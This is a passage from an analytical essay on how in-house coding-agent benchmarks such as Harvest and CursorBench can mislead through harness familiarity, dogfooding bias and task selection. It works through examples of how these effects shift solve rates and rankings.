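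The rejections depended much more on the harness. The check rejected 10 of 36 working solutions (28%) in OpenCode and 3 of 67 (4.5%) in the other two harnesses together. Terra attempted each task three times per harness, so the ten OpenCode rejections could come from as few as four tasks. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that company code is generally stricter than public code.

The check still affected the ranking. Terra passed the tests on 21.4% of its attempts in both Codex and OpenCode, but after the check its solve rate was 20.8% in Codex and 15.5% in OpenCode. An evaluation like Harvest, which judges code only by automatic tests, would have shown a tie.

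Coding conventions can be specific to one project. In one of the public tasks, an agent redesigned a project's homepage, and its solution passed the tests but was rejected. The agent had put some closing brackets on a new line, while the project's settings keep them on the same line, and the solution scored zero for fit with the repository in all three gradings. A harness with automatic formatting might well have prevented this.

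The engineers who reviewed CropEnterprise approved 99.6% of the criteria for fit with the repository, so the check reflects what their team wants and is useful for choosing an agent for them. It may be less useful for a team with different conventions, such as putting brackets on a new line.

### Unfamiliar code and a familiar harness

Private code can lower the score of every outside model because its languages, libraries and names are unfamiliar. If the scores all fall by about the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but outsiders underestimate how capable the models are. A private harness that the builder's own model is familiar with can raise that model's score alone and so change the ranking.

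Suppose the builder's model and another model would each solve 60% of similar tasks in public code. If the builder's code lowers both scores by ten points and the builder's harness raises its own model's score by five, the builder's model scores 55% and the other scores 50%. Readers would then think that both models were weaker than they are elsewhere, and that the builder's was better.

The effect of unfamiliar code on a model's score is hard to measure directly. A researcher could compare scores on public tasks with scores on similar private ones, but according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the gap can reflect several factors, including the model's exposure to the public tasks or their solutions and its familiarity with the repositories and their conventions. A lower score on private code does not show how much each factor contributed.

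Researchers can measure familiarity with a harness more easily, because they can run the same tasks in several harnesses. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, did this with open models before and after further training. One model, trained on recorded work in OpenHands, solved 49.7% of SWE-bench Verified there and 20.4% in mini-swe-agent, a very simple harness. The model from which it was made also did worse in the simple harness, falling from 25.2% to 14.0%. Subtracting one fall from the other gives the part that goes with the training:

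(49.7 − 20.4) − (25.2 − 14.0) = 18.1 points

About 18 of the 29 points seem to come from familiarity with OpenHands, and the other 11 from the simple harness being worse for this kind of model in general. The trained model also started from a higher score, so the effect of familiarity looks smaller in percentage terms: it lost 59% of its score, compared with 44% for the original.

In *Polar*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model inside different harnesses. The model gained 22.6 points in Codex, which OpenAI makes for its own models, but only 0.6 in Qwen Code. A possible reason is that training shifts a model's preferred actions towards those that work best in the training harness, as *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) reports. Presenting the same choices differently could make a trained model fail on most tasks.

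The advantage seems smaller for the strongest models. Liu and Han found that Claude Opus 5.5 had a lead of 0 to 4 points in Claude Code on their larger set of tasks, and no lead on the hard ones. Li and colleagues tested Claude and GPT models in their developers' own harnesses and in four alternatives. The developer's harness beat the best alternative in two of six comparisons. If all five harnesses were equally good, the developer's would win about one comparison in five by chance, so this result doesn't establish a home advantage, though a small one is still possible.

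Cursor trains its Composer models in the same harness it uses for CursorBench, and other companies' models have to use that harness too. Cursor also ran some of the other companies' models on two public tests. In eight of nine comparisons, they scored lower in Cursor's harness than their developers had reported, and the median shortfall was 3.5 points. Unfamiliarity with the harness probably doesn't explain all of the shortfall, because developers tend to publish results from favourable settings. The two largest shortfalls, 8.6 and 12.5 points, were for OpenAI models whose safety filters blocked some tasks, which Cursor counted as failures.

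A builder can also improve its harness until it suits the test. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *When Coding Agents Outpace Review*, used 43 tasks from company repositories to find weaknesses in a harness. Later releases raised the mean score on those tasks from 59.4 to 63.0 with the same model. Because the same tasks guided the changes and measured the result, some of the gain may not carry over to other work.

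The builder's own model still may not come first. On the version of CursorBench in the Composer 2 report, GPT-5.4 scored 63.9% in Cursor's harness and Composer 2 scored 61.3%. Cursor's staff work in that harness every day, so for them any advantage Composer gets from it is real and belongs in the score. GPT-5.4's lead could be larger or smaller for developers who use another harness.

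## Do the builder's engineers use AI the way other people do?

A tester can swap one harness for another, but the requests in an in-house evaluation still come from the builder's engineers. If other people ask an agent for different things, or word their requests differently, they may learn little from the score. Software companies used their staff as stand-ins for customers long before coding agents existed, and their experience gives some idea of when this works.

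### What dogfooding catches and misses

Harrison (2006), in *Eating Your Own Dog Food*, an editorial in IEEE Software, gives two stories about the term's origin. In one, the actor Lorne Greene advertised Alpo dog food on television in the 1980s, and the commercials mentioned that he fed it to his own dogs. In the other, the president of Kal Kan Pet Food ate a can of the company's product at each annual shareholders' meeting. According to *Origin of the term eating your own dog food*, a Stack Exchange discussion, the first known use in software was in 1988, when Paul Maritz, a manager at Microsoft, sent a colleague an email titled "Eating our own Dogfood" that challenged him to get more of the company's staff to use its networking software.

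Much of the evidence that dogfooding works is anecdotal. Joel Spolsky of Fog Creek Software gives an example in *What is the Work of Dogs in this Country?* (2001). About three weeks before the planned release of CityDesk, his company's program for building websites, he took a copy home and tried to build a site. His team had already tested every menu, but within a minute he found faults that stopped him from continuing.

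Interviews with software teams gave similar results. *User Feedback in Continuous Software Engineering* (2024) reports that developers found testing their own product especially helpful when they knew the field it served. It also warns that neither developers nor the friends and relatives some teams recruit are a random sample of users. These cheap tests helped teams find obvious faults before they released the product and watched what real users did. The findings are practitioners' accounts rather than counts of the faults each method found.

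In *Excessive dogfooding and zealotism*, Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, quotes at length from Harrison, who doubts that a company should rely on its own tools alone. Harrison argues that engineers who use only their employer's tools tend to repeat the tools' faults, because they may not know that anyone does things differently. New colleagues then learn through peer pressure to look down on the tools they used before. His example is a conversation with a manager at an unnamed company, so this is an experienced observer's opinion.

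Coffee (2006), in *Dog Food Doctrine Deserves Debate*, raised a similar doubt about Microsoft, whose developers were using Team Foundation Server, a system for coordinating software teams, while they built it. Microsoft's developers made products for sale, whereas many corporate teams write software for colleagues, fit it into a mixture of existing systems and respond to sudden demands from inside the company. A tool that suited Microsoft very well could therefore suit these teams badly. *Dogfooding Examples*, a blog post by Instabug, which sells tools to app developers, reports that Google skips dogfooding for the few products whose customers differ too much from its staff.

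Staff can also have a different set-up from users. In *Eat your own dog food*, Moskowitz proposed that system administrators keep test accounts with a new user's settings, so they could examine a problem under the user's conditions.

Research on designers who take themselves as the typical user is more systematic. In *Configuring the User as Everybody*, Oudshoorn, Rommes and Stienstra (2004) studied two Dutch online services from the 1990s that their makers intended for everyone. Volunteers, mostly male computer enthusiasts, designed one, the Amsterdam "digital city" DDS. A manufacturer built the other, New Topia, which people used through a television and a telephone line. Neither group tested its design much with outsiders before launch, and both services attracted mainly young men. Most other people stayed away rather than adapting the services to their own needs.

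Rommes (2000) uses the term "I-methodology" for the underlying habit, in which designers see themselves as representative of the users, often without noticing. In *Gendered User-Representations*, she reports that women made up 9% of DDS's users in its first year. Most internet users in 1994 were men anyway, so it's unclear how much the design contributed. Two cases are also too few to estimate how often such designs fail.

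Dogfooding is better for finding faults than for measuring how often they occur. One user is enough to show that a fault exists, so Spolsky didn't need to resemble his customers to learn that CityDesk couldn't build a site. But how well a solve rate measured on staff requests generalizes depends on how closely those requests resemble the target population's.

### How the staff word their requests

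Cursor reports that the median request in CursorBench is 390 characters, or roughly 65 words. The medians in the public tests it examined range from 1,185 to 3,055 characters.

These figures probably exaggerate the difference in how much information the agent receives. The request about the three retries is roughly 250 characters long, but it has two links, marked with @, to the code and the logs. The author of a GitHub issue might paste such material into the text, where it would count towards the length. The one-word request "fix" comes with a stack trace showing where the program crashed.

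Cursor's harness also gives the model information that the engineer did not type, including details of recent files and earlier messages. An engineer who knows this can leave a lot out of the prompt. The same prompt would be harder for a model to act on in a harness that passed along only the typed text.

Jha and colleagues read all 132 requests in Harvest and found several habits that are less common in GitHub issues. Besides using internal names without explaining them, engineers often report that an earlier change broke something and ask the agent to find the cause before proposing a fix. They also point to existing code and ask for more like it. One engineer wants a new type added everywhere a similar type appears, and names two examples to copy. Other requests include steps in Meta's workflow, such as opening a diff, assigning reviewers or carrying out a plan stored in a file. Most of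 the requests show at least one of these habits, though Jha and colleagues don't say how common each is.

Some of these habits are probably common elsewhere. Almost any team may need to repair something a recent change broke. Copying a pattern requires a codebase that already contains one, so a student starting a new project would ask for it less often. Assigning reviewers matters only to people who work with others, and Harvest doesn't score it because its tests check only the code.

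### What they ask for

Harvest's tasks fall into many categories, none with more than a quarter of the total. Refactoring and feature requests are the largest, and bug fixes have a smaller share than in CropEnterprise, where they are the majority. The two companies' engineers may do different work, but the two methods also select different kinds of conversation.

Three larger collections show what other people do with AI. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains conversations from developers who had installed Entire, a tool that records sessions with coding agents and stores them alongside the code. The September 2026 version has almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public repositories, three times as many sessions as in April. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues) analyses 13.5 million sessions by 3.2 million users of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's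 coding assistant, from the first week of June 2026. *DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026) started from more than a billion code completions, in which a model suggests the next lines as a programmer types.

| | SWE-chat | Copilot traces | DevBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | Developers of public projects who chose to record their sessions | Users of two Microsoft code editors, from US regions only | Users of code completion, from students to senior engineers |
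| Mix of work | Understanding code 18.2% of messages, version control 12.6%, new code 12.1%, debugging 12.1%, other 31.5% | Mostly reading code 30.5% of turns, no tools 20.2%, cycles of reading, editing and building 19.0% | Six kinds of completion in equal numbers |
| Session length | About 13 messages on average | Median of 3 messages and 4.2 minutes, average of 6.1 messages and 62.6 minutes | Does not apply |
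| Skill | Behaviour only, no measure of experience | Behaviour only, no measure of experience | Wide range, but no separate results by experience |

A turn in the Copilot traces is one message from the user and everything the agent does in response. In about half of the turns, the agent mostly reads code or uses no tools. Understanding code is also the most common specific request in SWE-chat. Harvest has no such tasks because its pipeline removes them, so their absence doesn't show that Meta's engineers rarely ask for explanations.

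The comparison is fairer without the SWE-chat messages about understanding code, those about version control, and those labelled "other". That leaves about 38% of the messages, of which 32% ask for new code, 32% concern debugging, and 36% cover refactoring, writing tests and setting up connections. Bug fixes make up less than a quarter of Harvest, so Meta's engineers may ask for them less often than SWE-chat's developers do. The evidence is weak, though, because Harvest counts whole tasks while SWE-chat counts messages, and one difficult bug can take many messages.

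The difference in how much code the agent writes also shrinks when the samples are made more comparable. In SWE-chat, agents wrote at least 99% of the committed code in 41% of sessions, while Meta's assistant entirely wrote about 65% of diffs. But Meta's method selects changes that contain code written by the assistant. Leaving out the SWE-chat sessions in which the agent wrote none of the committed code raises the 41% to 55%. Meta's rule that the engineer must have sent only one message could account for some of the remaining gap.

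If Copilot use is typical, that rule excludes most ordinary use, because only 6% of Copilot sessions consist of a single turn. The share of separate tasks that take one message could be higher, since a Copilot session lasts as long as the agent session stays open and may cover several unrelated requests.

SWE-chat's sessions are longer on average than Copilot's, but this may partly reflect how the data was collected. If a developer abandons all of the agent's work, Entire doesn't save the session to the repository. Short, failed attempts may therefore be missing from SWE-chat, while the Copilot traces include them.

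In SWE-chat, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46% of their messages. The rate was 74% for work on what users see on screen. Harvest leaves out requests that only change how a screen looks, so its score misses some of the work that users complain about most.

SWE-chat has its own dogfooding problem, because about 16% of its sessions come from the repository where Entire's staff build the recording tool. Messages about debugging version-control records have a 74% rate of complaints, and many of them may come from that repository, because Entire's product works with such records. Baumann and colleagues also warn that the developers in their data are early adopters and that the data does not cover private company code.

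### Heavy users and skilled users

Sampling sessions can give very different results from sampling people. Liu, Qiu and colleagues sort Copilot users into five groups by how their agents use tools.

| Group | Share of users | Median messages per user in the week | Typical use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Readers | 41.7% | 6 | Reading and searching code |
| Coders | 30.4% | 50 | A mix of reading, editing and running code |
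| Terminal users | 11.0% | 7 | Running commands |
| Deep-loop users | 9.2% | 6 | Long stretches of work by the agent alone |
| Chat-only users | 7.6% | 2 | Questions and answers without tools |

Coders make up 30% of the people but would send about 79% of the messages if every user sent the median number for their group. A builder that draws tasks at random from its logs therefore gets mostly the work of its heaviest users. This is appropriate if the evaluation is meant to cover all the work that people give to agents, but misleading for a reader who wants to know how well an agent serves a typical person.

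Engineers who build a coding agent probably resemble the coders more than the readers. The median Copilot user opened only two sessions during the week, while an engineer at Cursor presumably works with an agent every day. The size of the difference is unknown because neither Cursor nor Meta has published how its tasks divide among such groups.

None of the three collections shows whether the builders' engineers are more skilled than other users. A language model sorted SWE-chat's sessions by how the user behaved, and the most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who sticks to one goal and corrects details. The label describes behavior in a single session rather than skill, so a demanding beginner might receive it too. The Copilot traces contain no text, so they can't show whether a person who asks many questions is a beginner or a senior engineer exploring unfamiliar code.

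DevBench shows which difficulties recur among a broad group of users, but not how often each one occurs, because it is not a proportional sample of their work. Kumarappan and colleagues took 50,000 completions and deliberately included more of those that programmers had rejected or heavily edited. Three researchers labelled 3,000 of them, and the team used the labels to derive six categories of difficulty. AI models then wrote new examples, so that the test would not expose users' code, and human reviewers checked these examples. The final test has 50 tasks for each combination of category and programming language.

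DevBench also provides evidence that the mix of tasks matters. Kumarappan and colleagues compared success rates across 54 combinations of model and language. The average correlation between task categories was 0.44, where 1 means that two categories rank the combinations identically and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. The correlation between continuing a pattern and using a software library correctly was only 0.17. DeepSeek V4 Pro did very well at continuing patterns but solved 32.4% of the tasks on complex syntax, compared with 51.4% for GPT-5.5. If a company's staff often ask for more code like an existing example, an evaluation built from their requests could favour a model that would be a worse choice for other work. DevBench's tasks are much smaller than an agent's, so these results may not carry over to Harvest.

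### How people adapt to their agent

People also change how they work as they learn what an agent can do. An engineer makes a request, sees what goes wrong, and adds the missing detail next time. If a short request works, the engineer keeps writing short ones. After some months, the logs contain requests that suit the agent the staff have been using. The builder then turns these requests into tasks for other agents, which may need different instructions.

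The makers of a product can have especially strong habits of this kind. Kromatic, a consultancy, warns that they may unconsciously avoid uses they know are faulty, though it offers this as practical advice, not a finding. The peer pressure Harrison described could spread one engineer's way of working through a whole team.

According to Anthropic's account of Cursor's testing, Nate Schmidt, the engineer who maintains CursorBench, found that with Claude Fable 5 he no longer had to repeat his goals, remind the model of the context or spell out the solution. This is one person's experience on a page that promotes the model, but it suggests that the same engineer would write a different request for the same job when using a different model.

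Such adaptation can favour the agent that staff already use. Suppose that two agents would each solve 50% of the requests written by people who had used neither. After a year with agent A, the staff write requests on which A solves 60% and B solves 53%. A now leads by seven points, although neither agent is better in general. If the company switched to B, the staff would gradually learn to write for B, and the lead might disappear. The test could therefore mislead even the manager for whom the builder made it into keeping an agent that is no better than its rival.

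Engineers who adapt their requests to an agent's limits can also make the tasks easier for every model. A request written for an older agent may explain steps that a newer one would work out unaided, so evaluations built from old requests can overstate how well new models cope with little guidance.

Outside the company that builds a model, some users respond to failure by switching models. Users or the system switched models in about 6.4% of Copilot sessions. Just before a switch, 36% of attempts failed, compared with 8% normally. When users overrode the automatic choice of model, 51% of the switches were to a stronger one. Staff who have to use their employer's model don't have this option and may learn to work around its weaknesses instead.

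The builder could measure the effect by asking people who use different agents to write requests for the same code changes, then giving every request to every agent. If each agent did best on its own users' requests, adaptation would be a likely reason. Harvest can't show this, because all its requests come from users of one assistant. SWE-chat covers eight widely used agents, but people chose their own agent and project, so differences in their requests could have other causes.

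Habits can also change within months. Between the April and September versions of SWE-chat, the share of agent-written code that survived into commits rose from 44% to 59%. The models improved, but the number of repositories also more than tripled, and the share of sessions from Claude Code fell from 85% to 69%. Someone comparing a builder's spring sample with a public autumn sample could therefore mistake a change in tools or users for a difference between staff and outsiders.

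### Are short requests more realistic than GitHub issues?

Builders can reply that their staff's requests, even if unusual, are closer to ordinary use than the public tests are. GitHub issues often describe a symptom without saying what to do about it, whereas a message to an agent is usually an instruction. Engineers at Cursor and Meta use different assistants, but both groups write informal, incomplete requests, which suggests that the style comes more from talking to an agent than from either company's culture.

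SWE-chat partly supports the reply. The developers in SWE-chat also work through conversation, and they often add corrections and missing details after seeing what the agent has done. A short first message may therefore be typical, but it is often not the whole request. In Harvest, the agent under test receives only one message, so it never gets the correction a real user might send next. It also can't ask questions, but that probably matters less, because Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns in SWE-chat.

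Staff requests are therefore probably a better guide than GitHub issues to how people address an agent, even if they are a poor guide to how often people ask for each kind of work. Two newer tests, SWE-Together and SWE-Interact, are meant to restore the rest of the conversation by using SWE-chat's sessions to build a simulated user who responds as the agent works.

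## Are the sampled tasks easier or harder than other work?

Two decisions affect how hard the test is. Engineers first choose which jobs to give to an agent, and they tend to choose work they expect it to manage, which makes the recorded tasks easier than their work as a whole. The test's builder then chooses which recorded tasks to keep, often looking for hard ones so that good models get different scores.

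### What engineers hand over

For *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. They mostly gave the company's model, Claude, tasks that were self-contained, boring, easy to check, or too unimportant for code quality to matter. They kept most design decisions for themselves. More than half said they could fully hand over at most 20% of their work, although respondents used Claude in 59% of their work on average.

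Developers elsewhere make a similar distinction. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), 16 respondents considered agents unsuitable for complex tasks and 3 considered them suitable. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. 38% said they do a task themselves when the agent's work would need too much correction, and 59% said they do so when they would be faster alone.

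Staff often keep easy work because they can do it faster themselves. One engineer at Anthropic would probably not use Claude for a job of less than ten minutes. A sample of delegated tasks therefore leaves out some that an agent would almost certainly solve, along with many that it would fail.

Anthropic's *Economic Index*, which tracks how people use Claude, gives a rough idea of the overall effect. On a fixed set of test tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded half the time on jobs that would take a person about two hours. In real use in November 2025, Anthropic found that Claude succeeded half the time on jobs of about 3.5 hours for customers who connect their own software to it, and about 19 hours in the Claude app. One reason it gives is that users bring tasks they are confident will work. Selection explains only part of the gap, however, because users can also split a long job into steps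 and correct Claude along the way, and Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded.

For a manager choosing a model, this selection may not be an error, because the recorded tasks are the kind of work that staff give an agent. But an outsider who reads the score as the share of an engineer's job that AI can do will overestimate that share, because staff never gave the agent the hardest parts of the job.

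Staff hand over harder work as models improve. At Anthropic, planning and design grew from 1% to 10% of coding agent use in six months, and work on new features grew from 14% to 37%. A test built from past requests may therefore be easier than the work staff will delegate later.

### The tasks that METR's developers withheld

Delegation makes a sample easier only if engineers can tell in advance which tasks an agent will do well. An experiment by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, provides some evidence that they can, although METR designed it to compare how long tasks took with and without AI. METR paid 57 experienced open-source developers to work on their own projects. The developers listed each task before starting it, and METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI for that task.

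Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk doing them without AI. One wrote, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", referring to issues that would take 20 hours by hand. Other developers declined to take part. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

The experiment therefore lost many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and METR considers its results a likely lower bound on the benefit. Tasks took 18% less time with AI among the ten developers who had also taken part in an earlier study and 4% less among the 47 new ones, though both estimates are compatible with no benefit.

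The same preference that made AI look less useful than it was in METR's experiment can make it look more capable than it is in an in-house evaluation. At work, the developer doesn't have to do the 20-hour issue by hand, so they give it to the agent and it enters the log. The log omits the tasks that the developer preferred to do alone.

The size of the effect depends on how accurate developers' predictions are. Participants in METR's earlier study expected AI to speed them up but took 19% longer with it, which is a reason to doubt such predictions. However, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis of the newer data, reports that AI saved 12% of the time on tasks where developers had predicted it would save at least an hour, compared with 5% on other tasks. Developers seem to have a rough idea of what AI does well.

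When the reanalysis also filled in the missing tasks and developers with deliberately high values, the estimated speedup rose from about 6% to about 20%. Its author does not offer the higher figure as a best guess, and METR believes that developers withheld only a minority of tasks. Still, the increase shows that missing tasks could change the result more than the choice of statistical method would.

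### What happens when only successes remain

Even when an engineer gives a task to the agent, the agent's failures tend to drop out of the evaluation if its builder keeps only tasks that ended in merged code, which affects the scores.

A company has 1,000 tasks, half easy and half hard. Agents A and B each solve 90% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones, or 60% overall. Within each half, whether A solves a task has no bearing on whether B does. The staff are using A when the builder records the tasks, so A is the incumbent agent.

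A solves 450 of the easy tasks and 150 of the hard ones. If the builder keeps only these 600, three quarters of the test is easy. B then solves 405 of the easy tasks and 45 of the hard ones, for a score of 75%. B's score rises only because the test has lost most of its hard tasks.

Now suppose the builder wants a challenging test and keeps only the 400 tasks that A failed, of which 50 are easy and 350 are hard. B solves 45 of the easy tasks and 105 of the hard ones, for a score of 37.5%. B can therefore score 75% or 37.5% on the same company's work, and the builder could truthfully say of either test that its tasks come from real engineering work.

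The size of the shift depends on how much the agents agree about which tasks are easy. Write *a* and *b* for the chances that A and B solve a particular task, and *ā* and *b̄* for the averages of these chances over all tasks. The covariance of *a* and *b* is the average of (*a* − *ā*) · (*b* − *b̄*), which is positive if the agents tend to find the same tasks easy. Then

B's score on the tasks A solved = *b̄* + Cov(*a*, *b*) / *ā*

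B's score on the tasks A failed = *b̄* − Cov(*a*, *b*) / (1 − *ā*)

In the example, A's and B's chances of success are both 0.3 above average on every easy task and 0.3 below average on every hard one, so the covariance is 0.09. The formulas give B a score of 0.6 + 0.09/0.6 = 0.75 on A's successes and 0.6 − 0.09/0.4 = 0.375 on A's failures, as before. If all tasks were equally hard, the covariance would be zero and B would score 60% on both sets. The more an agent resembles A, the more its score rises on a test made of A's successes and falls on a test made of A's failures.

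### What happens to the incumbent agent

The builder will probably want to score A as well, and A has already attempted every task once. If a second attempt were a fresh draw, A would get the same scores as B, 75% and 37.5%. At the other extreme, if A succeeded and failed on exactly the same tasks each time, it would score 100% on its own successes and 0% on its own failures.

Real agents are somewhere in between. Jha and colleagues ran five models three times each on Harvest and report that the models consistently solved or consistently failed a substantial share of the tasks, while a smaller share gave mixed results. Liu and Han's reruns of hard public tasks changed a median of 13% of the outcomes, compared with the 30% that fresh draws would change in the example.

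If 13% of A's outcomes change, that is 130 of the 1,000 tasks. A's overall score stays at 60%, so about 65 tasks must change in each direction. A then solves 535 of the 600 tasks it solved before and 65 of the 400 it failed.

| Tasks that the builder keeps | B's score | A's score if 13% of its outcomes change | A's score if none change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 1,000 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| The 600 that A solved | 75% | 89% | 100% |
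| The 400 that A failed | 37.5% | 16% | 0% |
| The 600 that A solved and half of those it failed | 66% | 71% | 75% |

A and B are equally good, but A, the incumbent, leads by 14 points on tasks it had succeeded at and trails by about 21 on tasks it had failed. A manager choosing between them would keep or replace A depending on which set of tasks they used as the test, with no good reason for either choice.

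The last row of the table accounts for human repairs. Engineers can often correct an agent's faulty code and merge the result, and a builder that looks only at merged code will include the task in the test. If engineers repair a random half of A's failures, the test has 800 tasks. B's score falls from 75% to 66%, closer to its true 60%, and A's lead shrinks from 14 points to about 5.

Engineers do repair AI-written code. Some of Anthropic's staff told the company that tasks took longer with Claude because they had to debug and clean up its code. In the first version of Meta's test, the assistant did not write all of the code in about 35% of the diffs. People may have repaired its work in those diffs or just added to it. At Cursor, the accepted answer also seems to be whatever the engineer finally submitted. According to *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?*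 (2026), the Cursor researcher Sasha Rush wrote on Hacker News that engineers record their questions and then the pull requests they submit as answers.

Harvest's scores also suggest that acceptance is a weaker filter than in the pure example. Every task in it ended in merged code after a single message to Meta's assistant, yet the best of the five models solved only 58.2%. If the assistant had completed all the tasks unaided, a strong model should have done better. Engineers may have repaired the assistant's code before merging it. The tests may also require more than the engineer asked for, since the engineer could judge the original change by eye.

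### How builders make their tests harder

A builder with only 132 tasks has good reason not to fill the test with easy ones, because a task that every model solves costs money to run and doesn't help separate the models. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, estimate that a few thousand examples are enough to detect an improvement in accuracy from 80% to 81%. Detecting one from 98% to 98.1%, which removes the same share of the remaining errors, takes about a hundred times as many.

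One remedy is to remove tasks once models have solved them. Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line tasks, did this in version 4.0. On Terminal-Bench, such a change is a reason to rerun every model, because scores on the old and new sets are not comparable. Cursor says it updates its own test regularly, partly to keep it from becoming saturated, meaning that leading models solve nearly everything.

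Removing tasks that every agent solves lowers the scores but doesn't change the ranking. Suppose one agent solves 70 of 100 tasks and another solves 64, and both always solve the same 40. Without those 40, the first agent solves 30 of 60, or 50%, and the second solves 24 of 60, or 40%. The first agent still leads, but by 10 percentage points instead of 6.

A new model that the builder tests later might fail some of the 40 discarded tasks, and the test would no longer detect those failures. Bowman and Dahl make this objection to tests that contain only a reference model's failures, since such tests can leave out whole skills that the task requires but the reference model has already mastered. A model can rank first on such a test by making different mistakes from the reference model, even if it doesn't make fewer. In the same paper, they also doubt questions drawn from product use, because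 people ask only for what they think the product can do. Builders who collect hard requests from an agent's logs may therefore run into both problems.

OpenAI chose the problems in OpenAI-Proof Q&A by how hard they were for people. Each had delayed one of the company's major projects by at least a day.

### Tests selected against one model

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the effects of filtering a test against a particular model. They used four public sets of language questions and 18 models common at the time. In one set, MNLI, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

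Phang and colleagues' filter starts with a partly trained version of one model, which they call the adversary, and records the model's internal representation of each question. It trains many simple classifiers on random portions of these representations, then discards the questions that most of the classifiers get right. It repeats this until few questions drop out. Phang and colleagues ran the filter with each of the 18 models as the adversary, then scored fully trained versions of all 18 on the remaining questions.

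Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI set, but none scored above 45% on the questions left after filtering with one of the strongest adversaries, where guessing would give about 33%. Filtering lowered the rankings of models built from the same base as the adversary the most. All of these dropped several places except the weakest, which were already near the bottom, and none rose. This matches what the covariance formula predicts for agents that resemble A.

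The order of the other models changed too, which the example with A and B does not predict. Phang and colleagues suggest this happened because the scores were close together. After strong filtering, all the models scored between about 35% and 45% on MNLI, so a few lucky answers could move a model several places. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found the same pattern among AI models that grade other models' answers. On one test, the scores of all 21 graders fell within a range of 13.5 points, with an average gap of 0.6 points between graders next to each other in the ranking, and small differences in score produced large changes in rank. On another test, the same graders' scores covered a range of 60 points.

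Phang and colleagues also found that the questions left after filtering were more often ones whose answers human annotators had disagreed about. Selecting coding tasks that a model fails can likewise favor flawed ones, because an agent may fail a task whose tests reject correct code. OpenAI audited the SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 kept failing and found faults in more than half of them. Anyone who built a benchmark from a model's failures without checking them would get a higher share of broken tasks as well as hard ones.

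These experiments used older models and short questions with a fixed set of answers, so their exact figures are weak evidence about coding agents. But the mechanism does not depend on the type of task. It requires only a test made from one model's failures and a model that tends to fail on the same items again.

### When different agents get different tasks

Many developers now use several models and choose among them by the difficulty of the task. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 73% said they do this. According to Anthropic, Nate Schmidt's team at Cursor gives routine work to faster, lighter models and uses Claude Fable 5 for the hardest problems. An evaluation built only from Fable's sessions would be much harder than one built from a lighter model's sessions, even if the same engineers were working on the same code.

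Switching between agents can also combine the two kinds of selection. Suppose that the staff in the earlier example try A first, turn to B when A fails, and merge the code if B succeeds. B solves 150 of the 400 tasks that A fails. If a builder made a test from only those 150 tasks, and neither agent's results changed on a rerun, B would score 100% and A would score 0%, although each solves 60% of all tasks.

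Engineers are likely to remember a task that one model failed and another solved, and to suggest it when colleagues ask for hard examples. No builder has described making a test in exactly this way, but a builder could check for the problem by recording which agents had attempted each task before it was added to the test.

### Why lines of code are a poor measure of difficulty

Builders often describe a task's difficulty by the size of the accepted change. Cursor, for example, compares its median of 181 lines with the 7 to 10 in two public tests. But Jain calls lines of code an imperfect measure of difficulty. In the task about the three retries, tracing the error to esbuild is hard, but the fix could be as short as upgrading esbuild or rewriting one line. Conversely, renaming a function throughout a large codebase can change thousands of lines and require almost no thought.

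A single task can also distort a test's average. Harvest's median change is 39 lines, but its mean is 698. The largest of its 132 tasks changes 77,879 lines, which adds 590 lines to the mean. Without it, the mean of the other 131 tasks is about 109 lines. No task in Harvest touches more than 21 files, so the largest change averages at least 3,700 lines per file. People rarely type that much code per file by hand, so the change is probably mostly generated code or data. Jha and colleagues attribute the long tail to large changes that agents wrote.

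Agents may also write more code than people do for the same job. If so, the accepted changes in a test will grow as staff rely more on agents, even if the requests get no harder. This could partly explain why CursorBench's tasks had doubled in size by version 3, although Cursor also added harder problems, such as investigating production logs and running long experiments.

Solve rates for the same model confirm that the size of a test's changes, in lines, is a weak guide to its difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 58.2% of the tasks in CursorBench-3 and also 58.2% of those in Harvest, although the median change in CursorBench is more than four times as large. In Cursor's harness, it solved 75.8% of SWE-bench Multilingual, whose changes are about a twentieth of the size of CursorBench's. The tests use different harnesses and grading methods, and models may have seen the public tasks in training,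 so these rates do not isolate the effect of size.

A coding test can be harder without requiring longer changes. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by the AI company Cognition. Open-source maintainers wrote the tasks and set the standards for acceptable code. Automatic checks and AI reviewers grade agents' work against those standards. The changes are smaller than those in DeepSWE, another recent test, but the test is harder for agents because they also have to meet the maintainers' standards for code quality.

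The solve rates of a fixed group of models are a better measure of difficulty than line counts. Jha and colleagues call a Harvest task easy if all five models solve it in all three runs, medium if two to four models do, and hard if at most one does. These labels depend on the models chosen, and a task that is hard now may be easy for newer models. But they relate more directly to scores than line counts do, and a builder can publish them without revealing private code.

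### Do rankings survive a change in difficulty?

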